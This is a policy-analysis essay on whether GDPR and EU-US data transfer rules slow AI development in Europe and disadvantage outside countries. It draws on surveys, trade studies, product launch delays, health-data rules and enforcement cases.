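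There is even less evidence on hiring. The same study found that American residents contributed more to European companies' AI patents than European residents did to American companies' patents. A French engineer who has moved to California counts as an American resident, so these figures don't show whether Europe is losing its researchers.

### What companies report

German companies increasingly say that the GDPR hinders AI. In surveys by Bitkom, a digital industry association, the share saying so rose from 34% in 2022–2023 to 52% in 2024, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. The research institute ZEW, which surveyed companies in the information economy, found a rise from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. The difference between the two surveys shows how much the results depend on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question. More companies were also trying to use AI by 2024, so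 more of them could have encountered obstacles under the GDPR.

Companies may blame a regulation for projects that would have failed anyway, so sales figures are a useful check on their claims. Blind, Niebel and Rammer used ZEW data up to 2020 and found no fall in total innovation. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8%. Some companies may have adapted old products to the law instead of inventing new ones.

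A few large companies may have benefited from the GDPR. Cao and Kretschmer studied 11 major American financial companies and found that those with more European business invested more in AI. The GDPR had forced them to organise their data, which they also needed to do for machine learning. These results are a poor guide to European start-ups, which have less data to organise and less money to pay for the work.

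*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) tracked the world's largest research spenders from 2013 to 2023 and found that stricter privacy laws led to a significant fall in research spending by drug companies, whose AI projects often need patients' records. The study measured all of their research spending, not just spending on AI.

Martin and von Grafenstein began their review expecting only modest effects, but concluded that the GDPR is, on balance, having a significant negative effect on innovation, even after rejecting several of the most quoted numbers. Their conclusion is reasonable for start-ups and medical research, but the AI estimates they accept are small and end in 2021.

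### Why AI products reach Europe late

The headline of Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) gives the usual explanation for late launches. Data protection rules did delay several products, but Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law.

| Product | Withheld from | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | March 2023 | The Italian data protection authority cited the GDPR | Returned after about four weeks |
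| Google's Bard | Spring 2023 | The Irish authority wanted more information on privacy | Launched in the EU in July 2023 |
| Meta AI | June 2024 | Meta cited the Irish authority's request to delay training on users' posts | A limited version launched in March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | July 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable European regulation | The licence for Llama 4 still excluded EU companies in April 2025 |
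| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | Apple cited the DMA | Launched in the EU in spring 2025 |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | June 2026 | Apple cited the DMA | Apple gave no launch date |
| Google's Gemini Spark | September 2026 | Google gave no reason | Still unavailable that month |

Apple said that EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made for launching Siri AI under the DMA (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). This is Apple's account of the negotiation, and the company has a commercial interest in turning its customers against the DMA. Chinese users must also wait (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), and the DMA can't be the reason for their delay.

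Google's case is harder to interpret. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company blocked Gemini Spark, which runs errands on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The DMA doesn't apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but both have privacy laws similar to the GDPR. Data protection is therefore a plausible reason for the block, though Google may treat Europe as one region.

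David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the Italian ban to study generative AI directly, comparing programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, partly because people found ways around the block. The short ban on a finished product caused little lasting harm, but the study did not measure the cost of training a model under the GDPR.

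A US-EU data transfer deal would not have prevented these delays, because the disputes over ChatGPT, Bard and Meta AI concerned how the companies used data and what they told people, not whether they could send the data to the United States.

### Limits on using data, limits on moving it, and uncertainty

A start-up in Porto that wants to train a customer service model on recorded phone calls needs a legal ground for using the recordings, and may have to remove names and health details first. Meeting these requirements costs money and could make the model worse. The expense would be the same even if every computer involved were in Portugal.

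The start-up then rents processors in Virginia. It may need contractual clauses and a legal assessment to move data there, but a transfer deal can remove most of that work.

It also can't be sure that the Portuguese regulator will agree that its interest in training outweighs the callers' rights, or that the transfer framework will survive in court. A durable deal would settle only the doubt about the framework.

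The main studies mostly measure the cost of using data and the uncertainty about it. The fall in venture deals, the disappearance of apps and the first two years of the storage gap all happened while Privacy Shield was in force. Demirer and colleagues also excluded multinationals, which have the most reason to move data between countries. These studies therefore can't support the claim that Europe needs a transfer deal to catch up in AI, though they may support changes to the GDPR itself.

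Uncertainty about the rules may slow AI development more than the rules themselves. About 80% of the German companies in Bitkom's surveys called this uncertainty a key challenge. Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that investors held back partly because they didn't know what regulators would accept. According to the economics newsletter Silicon Continent, the GDPR lets member states set their own privacy rules in 15 areas. Martin and von Grafenstein describe economists at a European public institution who had to limit their collection of prices from websites because they might accidentally copy personal data from product reviews.

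The two reviewers disagree about the remedy. Martin wants lawmakers to loosen the limits on collecting, using and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the GDPR already allows much of what researchers want and blames cautious compliance departments and unclear guidance. If he is right, better guidance could help AI developers without reducing anyone's rights.

American developers that serve Europeans bear some of these costs too, but they can launch and earn money at home before complying with EU rules, while the start-up in Porto has to comply from its first day. CERRE argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small companies more, and that some of the EU's proposed simplifications could end up helping the largest ones.

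### What people gain from the rules

NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive after the GDPR. Online tracking also fell at first. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research on European news sites, where the average number of third-party cookies served to European visitors dropped from about 87 to 32, then rose to 58. With less tracking, companies have less personal data to leak or use for AI training.

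Supporters of the GDPR often add that people will use new technology more readily if they trust it. The reviewers found only one study that tested whether the law had increased trust, and it found no increase. People who distrust a company often use its products anyway.

The stronger argument for the GDPR is that privacy is valuable even if it doesn't help the economy. None of the main estimates includes the value of preventing a chatbot from revealing someone's medical details, for example, so they can't show that the law's costs exceed its benefits. Privacy and better AI can also go together. CERRE cites more diverse training data, which can make a model less biased and more useful to the people it describes.

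### A study that could settle the matter

To measure how transfer rules affect AI developers, researchers need a sudden change in those rules while the limits on using data stay the same. The annulment of Privacy Shield in July 2020 was such a change. More than 5,000 companies used Privacy Shield, most of them small or medium-sized, according to ITIF's *The Role and Value of Standard Contractual Clauses in EU-U.S. Digital Trade* (2020). FPF's *Schrems II Put Privacy Shield Program at Risk* reports that at least 259 of the companies had their headquarters in Europe.

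Researchers could compare European companies whose American suppliers relied only on Privacy Shield with those whose suppliers already used standard contractual clauses. But the 2020 Schrems II judgment, which struck down Privacy Shield, also made the clauses riskier to use, so it affected both groups. Few European companies were training large models at the time anyway.

If the court annulled the current framework because the FTC has lost its independence, researchers would have a better experiment, since the clauses would remain usable. They could track how much American computing power each group rented, how often it retrained its models and when it released new products. They would need contracts and usage records from cloud companies, and should start collecting them before the judgment.

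Brazil's adequacy decision of January 2026 offers a test that doesn't depend on a court. The EU's new trade agreement with Brazil and its neighbours could also increase business, but it includes Argentina and Uruguay, which have had adequacy decisions for more than a decade. If European orders for AI services grew faster in Brazil than in those two countries, the adequacy decision would be a likely reason.

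Neither experiment would measure the effect of limits on using data. If the EU adopts its proposed AI clause, researchers could compare European developers that train on personal data with those that train on satellite images or machine readings, and make the same comparison in the United States. If the European developers that use personal data improved more than the other groups, that would suggest the old rules had slowed them.

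## Do outside countries lose when the EU and the United States align?

Countries whose data protection the EU has not recognized as adequate may be losing digital business to countries with that recognition, but no one has measured how much. They have less reason to complain about access to data, because developers anywhere can collect public web pages, and the EU's new rules on medical records currently exclude developers in the United States as well as in Kenya. Their strongest complaint is about their lack of influence, since the EU and the United States settle terms that other countries later have to meet.

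An essay in Privacy Laws & Business argues that the EU's adequacy system disproportionately burdens poorer countries. It notes that no African country had an adequacy decision as of 2025, although South Africa modelled its privacy law on the GDPR. There was still no decision for an African country in late 2026. However, the essay is about EU adequacy in general. A deal between the EU and the United States harms Kenya only if Kenya does worse than it would if American companies also had to rely on contracts for data transfers.

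### How much trade recognition brings

*Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) examines whether digital trade grew faster than other trade after 14 adequacy decisions made from 2000 to 2020, including Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. It defines digital trade as publishing, broadcasting, telecoms, IT services and electronic equipment. It uses a gravity model, a standard method that explains trade between two countries by factors such as their size, the distance between them and their trade agreements.

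The model produces a coefficient, β, for each relationship. The formula 100 × (e^β − 1) turns it into a percentage.

| Trade between | β | Extra digital trade, relative to other trade |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and recognised countries other than the US | 0.083 | 8.7% |
| The EU and the US, under the first two deals | 0.081 | 8.4%, but less certain |
| The US and other recognised countries | 0.085 | 8.9% |
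| Recognised countries other than the US | 0.031 | No clear effect |

An EU-US data deal seems to help some third countries. An EU adequacy decision lets a company in Israel receive European data and pass it to another recognised country, so recognised countries may also trade more with each other. *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "club effect" and concludes that it appears only if the United States is one of the recognised countries. Israel or New Zealand could therefore lose business if the Court of Justice annulled the EU-US deal.

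These estimates depend on the definition of digital trade. When the researchers added finance, business services, medicines, education and health care, the effect on trade with the EU disappeared. They also had no data after 2020, so the study can't measure the value of recognition to companies that sell AI services.

### Gains that may come from someone else

When a Madrid insurer hires a company in Buenos Aires to analyse its customers' calls, the gravity model shows more trade between Spain and Argentina, whether or not another outside country has lost business. Colombia has lost the business Argentina gained if the insurer would otherwise have hired a company in Bogotá, but no outside country has lost anything if the insurer would have done the work itself.

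A second method, synthetic control, addressed the question more directly. It compared Argentina's trade after 2003, when the EU recognised its data protection as adequate, with that of an artificial Argentina built from a weighted average of other Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. The real Argentina's total digital trade was no higher than the artificial one's. It traded more with recognised countries other than the United States and less with the United States, so it seems to have mostly switched trading partners rather than added new ones. Israel's digital trade rose overall, and New Zealand's rose slightly.

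However, synthetic control assumes that Argentina's adequacy decision had no effect on the comparison countries, so it cannot test whether the decision harmed them. If Colombia had lost contracts to Argentina, the artificial Argentina would have done worse, and the comparison would have overstated how much the decision helped the real one.

A later paper, *International regulatory cooperation and services trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that adequacy raised Argentina's exports of digitally deliverable services to other recognised countries by around 28%, and Uruguay's by 11%. The effect can take five years or more to develop fully. Gains this large make it worth finding out where the business came from, which the estimates don't show.

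Sales records from individual companies could show whether outside countries lose business. Researchers would need to know what service exporters in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines sold to European customers before and after July 2023, when the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF) began, and before and after January 2026, when the EU recognized Brazil's data protection as adequate. If their European sales fell in the services where American or Brazilian competitors gained, the records would solidly support the complaint that these agreements hurt countries left out of them.

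### A simulation of the world's data rules

The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) simulates how global trade and output would change if governments rewrote their rules on data flows. It covers every region, including countries that no adequacy study examines.

| Scenario | World GDP | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country drops its rules on data flows | −0.9% | About −1.5% | Slightly under +0.5% |
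| Every country allows flows with safeguards | +1.8% | +0.5% | About +5% |
| Rival blocs restrict flows to each other | −0.9% | −0.9% | About −0.5% |
| Every country requires case-by-case approval | −4.5% | About −5.3% | About −2.5% |

None of the scenarios represents an agreement between the EU and the United States alone. The third comes closest, because it divides the world into a Western bloc, an Eastern bloc and countries in neither. Lower-middle-income countries gain 0.2% in that scenario, mainly because many of them stay out of both blocs and keep trading with everyone. The modellers assumed that neither bloc would punish countries for staying out, which may be optimistic given Indonesia's and Argentina's negotiations with Washington.

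Poor countries do better in the second scenario, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that customers buy more from companies they trust. In the model, those extra sales offset the higher cost of exporting under safeguards. The economists estimated the size of this benefit partly from an online survey of 85 businesses. On average, respondents expected flexible safeguards to raise their data management costs by 9.5% and their sales by 13.5%, but about a third said they didn't know. If trust matters less than respondents guessed, countries that now have no rules would gain less by adopting some, and might lose.

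OECD/WTO acknowledge that the model also leaves out economies of scale and network effects, the advantages a digital company gains as it grows. Governments that restrict data exports often hope to give local companies time to gain those advantages, so the simulation can't refute India's argument for keeping its options open.

The economists describe their scenarios as hypothetical and don't claim to measure today's rules. They could test the outsiders' complaint fairly directly by lowering the cost of data transfers between the EU and the United States, leaving every other country's costs unchanged, and seeing whose exports fell.

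### Medical records for Boston and Nairobi

Training data is harder to get for medical AI than for chatbots, because developers can't collect hospital records from the open web. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use patients' records for purposes beyond the patients' own care, though patients can opt out. Most kinds of data should be available by March 2029 and the rest by March 2031, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation*.

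A laboratory will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. If it gets one, the staff named in the permit will log in to a secure processing environment, a closed computer system for working on the health records. They may train a diagnostic model there. But the access body must check anything they want to download and may release only non-personal data, so the laboratory could probably download the model only if nobody could extract patients' details from it.

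Under Article 87 of the European Union's regulation, access bodies must store and process personal health data inside the EU or in a place covered by an adequacy decision. Contractual clauses are not enough. A Dutch access body could therefore use a computing centre in São Paulo but not one in Nairobi. It is less clear whether it could use one in Virginia, because the exception applies to a country, territory or sector with an adequacy decision, whereas the US decision covers only companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework (DPF). If Virginia does qualify, annulling the DPF would end the arrangement, and contractual clauses could not replace it.

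But adequacy doesn't give a foreign laboratory the right to apply for European health data. The Commission must first recognise the laboratory's country in one of two ways. The country can become an authorised participant in the European system, but only from March 2035. Or the Commission can find that the country gives European applicants access to its own health data on terms no more restrictive than Europe's. As of April 2026, there was no precise timetable for such findings, according to *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on international and third country access* (Cascini, Valenzano and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding guide that the EU helped to fund.

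PHG Foundation's *The European Health Data Space and the UK* calls Britain's route into the data space "largely unclear", even though Britain is a close neighbour of the EU and has an adequacy decision.

| | Start-up in Boston | Laboratory in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for European records | Only after the Commission recognises the US for health data | Only after it recognises Kenya for health data |
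| Opening personal data remotely, once eligible | Can use the DPF if it has certified | Needs clauses or another safeguard until Kenya gains adequacy |
| Hosting records for a European access body | Uncertain, and only if it has certified | Not until Kenya gains adequacy |

The second row treats logging in from abroad as a transfer. Cascini and colleagues think it may be one, depending on how the system works and what the user can see. A university in Boston would usually be in the same position as the Nairobi laboratory, because non-profit universities generally fall outside the FTC's authority and so can't join the DPF. Member states may also add their own conditions for foreign users.

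A gap between rich and poorer countries could open later. To satisfy the reciprocity test, a country would have to offer Europeans searchable catalogues and a secure way to study individual records without names, as well as anonymous statistics. Rich countries can build those systems more easily. The guideline does allow the Commission to recognise a country for only some types of data, which might let Kenya begin with electronic patient records. It also suggests that access bodies could charge foreign applicants more to cover the extra legal and security checks, and small laboratories would find the higher fees harder to afford.

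But the United States isn't close to getting in either. Atlantic Council (2026) finds it unclear whether the two sides can reconcile their approaches to AI and health data in the short term. For now, Kenya's problem is a European rule that applies to almost everyone outside the EU, and a better transfer deal between the EU and the United States wouldn't change that rule.

American research data is more open to Kenya. Since April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has closed its controlled data collections to institutions in China, Russia and the four other countries named in the Justice Department's bulk data rule. These collections include the genetic and medical information of research volunteers. Kenya isn't on the list, so the Nairobi laboratory may apply on broadly the same terms as the one in Boston, though it must show that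 its computers meet a demanding security standard. A laboratory in Shanghai can't apply at all, but that is because of Washington's rivalry with Beijing, which predates the current transatlantic deal.

Once the European system opens, access bodies could publish how many applications they receive from each country, how many they refuse and why. Those figures would show whether American applicants gained access years before equally careful African ones.

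### Are Chinese companies punished more harshly?

The Alipay case that the Future of Privacy Forum cites involved an order to destroy AI models, but its facts were fairly ordinary. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million people without their valid consent. Alipay used the data to build a scoring model that predicted whether a customer would have enough money in the account to pay Apple. Most of those people had never used Kakao Pay for an Apple purchase.

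In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company Alipay to destroy a scoring model because of an unlawful data transfer. It also punished companies from outside China, fining Kakao Pay about 6 billion won and Apple about 2.4 billion won. Destroying a large language model would cost far more, and no regulator has yet ordered that for an unlawful transfer.

Four months later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million: €485 million for transferring European users' data to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers properly. The commission found that TikTok hadn't shown that the data received protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China opened it. During the inquiry, TikTok said it didn't store European data on Chinese servers, then admitted that it had found a small amount there. The commission gave the company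 six months to comply or stop the transfers, and TikTok appealed.

American companies have faced similar treatment. Ireland's 2023 fine against Meta for transfers to the United States was more than twice as large. In August 2024, the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to its American headquarters for more than two years without a valid transfer tool. The data included location records, identity documents and, for some drivers, criminal and medical information.

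The difference between the American companies and TikTok came afterwards. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF) gave Meta a way out of its suspension order, and Uber had already begun using the framework when the Dutch authority announced its fine. TikTok can't expect similar relief, because China would have to accept limits on its intelligence agencies and give Europeans an independent remedy. This relief is the clearest advantage that American companies get from the deal. Critics can fairly call it political, since the Commission spent years negotiating with Washington, but the United States had to change its surveillance rules to obtain it.

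Fines alone can't prove equal treatment, because they leave out cases regulators never opened. A fair comparison would need every complaint about foreign transfers, sorted by destination, with how long each took and why the authority closed it.

### Absent from the room

In September 2024, a United Nations advisory body counted how many countries took part in seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, including those of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118, mostly poorer countries, took part in none.

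The count shows a clear imbalance in participation, but it doesn't measure influence. Several of the initiatives had overlapping membership, and a country could sign a declaration without having affected its wording. Some initiatives have also become more open since then. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to all governments, and India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026.

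The EU-US data negotiations were more exclusive than any of these forums. The Philippine government had no say in the rules that workers in Manila must follow when they grade chatbot responses. This is a loss of influence for the Philippines, even if the grading makes the workers' employer richer.

But disagreement between the EU and the United States can be worse for other countries than agreement. Argentina risks its EU adequacy decision by promising the United States that it will recognise American data protection. If the EU accepted American protection as a whole, Argentina could keep both promises. A lasting agreement would remove a conflict that small countries can't resolve themselves, but it would also make it harder for them to play one side against the other.

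The drafts of these agreements would be better evidence than lists of members. Researchers could compare the changes outside governments asked for with the final texts to see whether those with a seat got more of what they asked for.

### Whose words train the models

In a 2024 audit of nearly 4,000 public AI datasets, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that organisations in North America and Europe had created datasets containing about 93% of the text. Organisations in Africa and South America together accounted for less than 0.2%. The researchers recorded who compiled each dataset, not who wrote the text, so a Kenyan's posts would count as American if they were in a dataset compiled in California.

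Language figures don't have that problem. About 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were English. Meta said in 2024 that just over 5% of Llama 3's training data was in languages other than English, and that it covered more than 30 of them. Companies have since disclosed less about their data, and newer models handle many more languages well, so these shares may no longer be typical.

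English dominates the public web, and Swahili, with tens of millions of speakers, makes up well under 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use. Transfer rules didn't cause this imbalance. The same archive is available in Nairobi and Boston, and copying a public page probably isn't a transfer under those rules.

Organisations in countries outside every deal can also use open-weight models. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili, and didn't need the EU or the United States to recognise Kenyan law to do so. Once an organisation has downloaded a model's weights, a foreign government also can't cut off its access overnight, the way the US government cut off users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

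China is the strongest evidence that a country can build advanced AI without an adequacy decision. Its best open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones, even though Europe punishes unlawful data transfers to China and the United States blocks sales of sensitive data to it. But China also has an enormous home market, thousands of experienced engineers and companies that can spend billions on computing. A laboratory in Nairobi has none of these, so China's success is weak evidence about its prospects.

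Researchers could gather the missing evidence by surveying laboratories in countries without an EU adequacy decision about which datasets, customers and partners they had lost in the past two years, and why. If the laboratories mostly blamed European privacy rules, an adequacy decision would help them a great deal. It would help much less if they blamed the price of processors, because developers in Kenya, for example, would still have to rent computing power abroad after the country gained adequacy.
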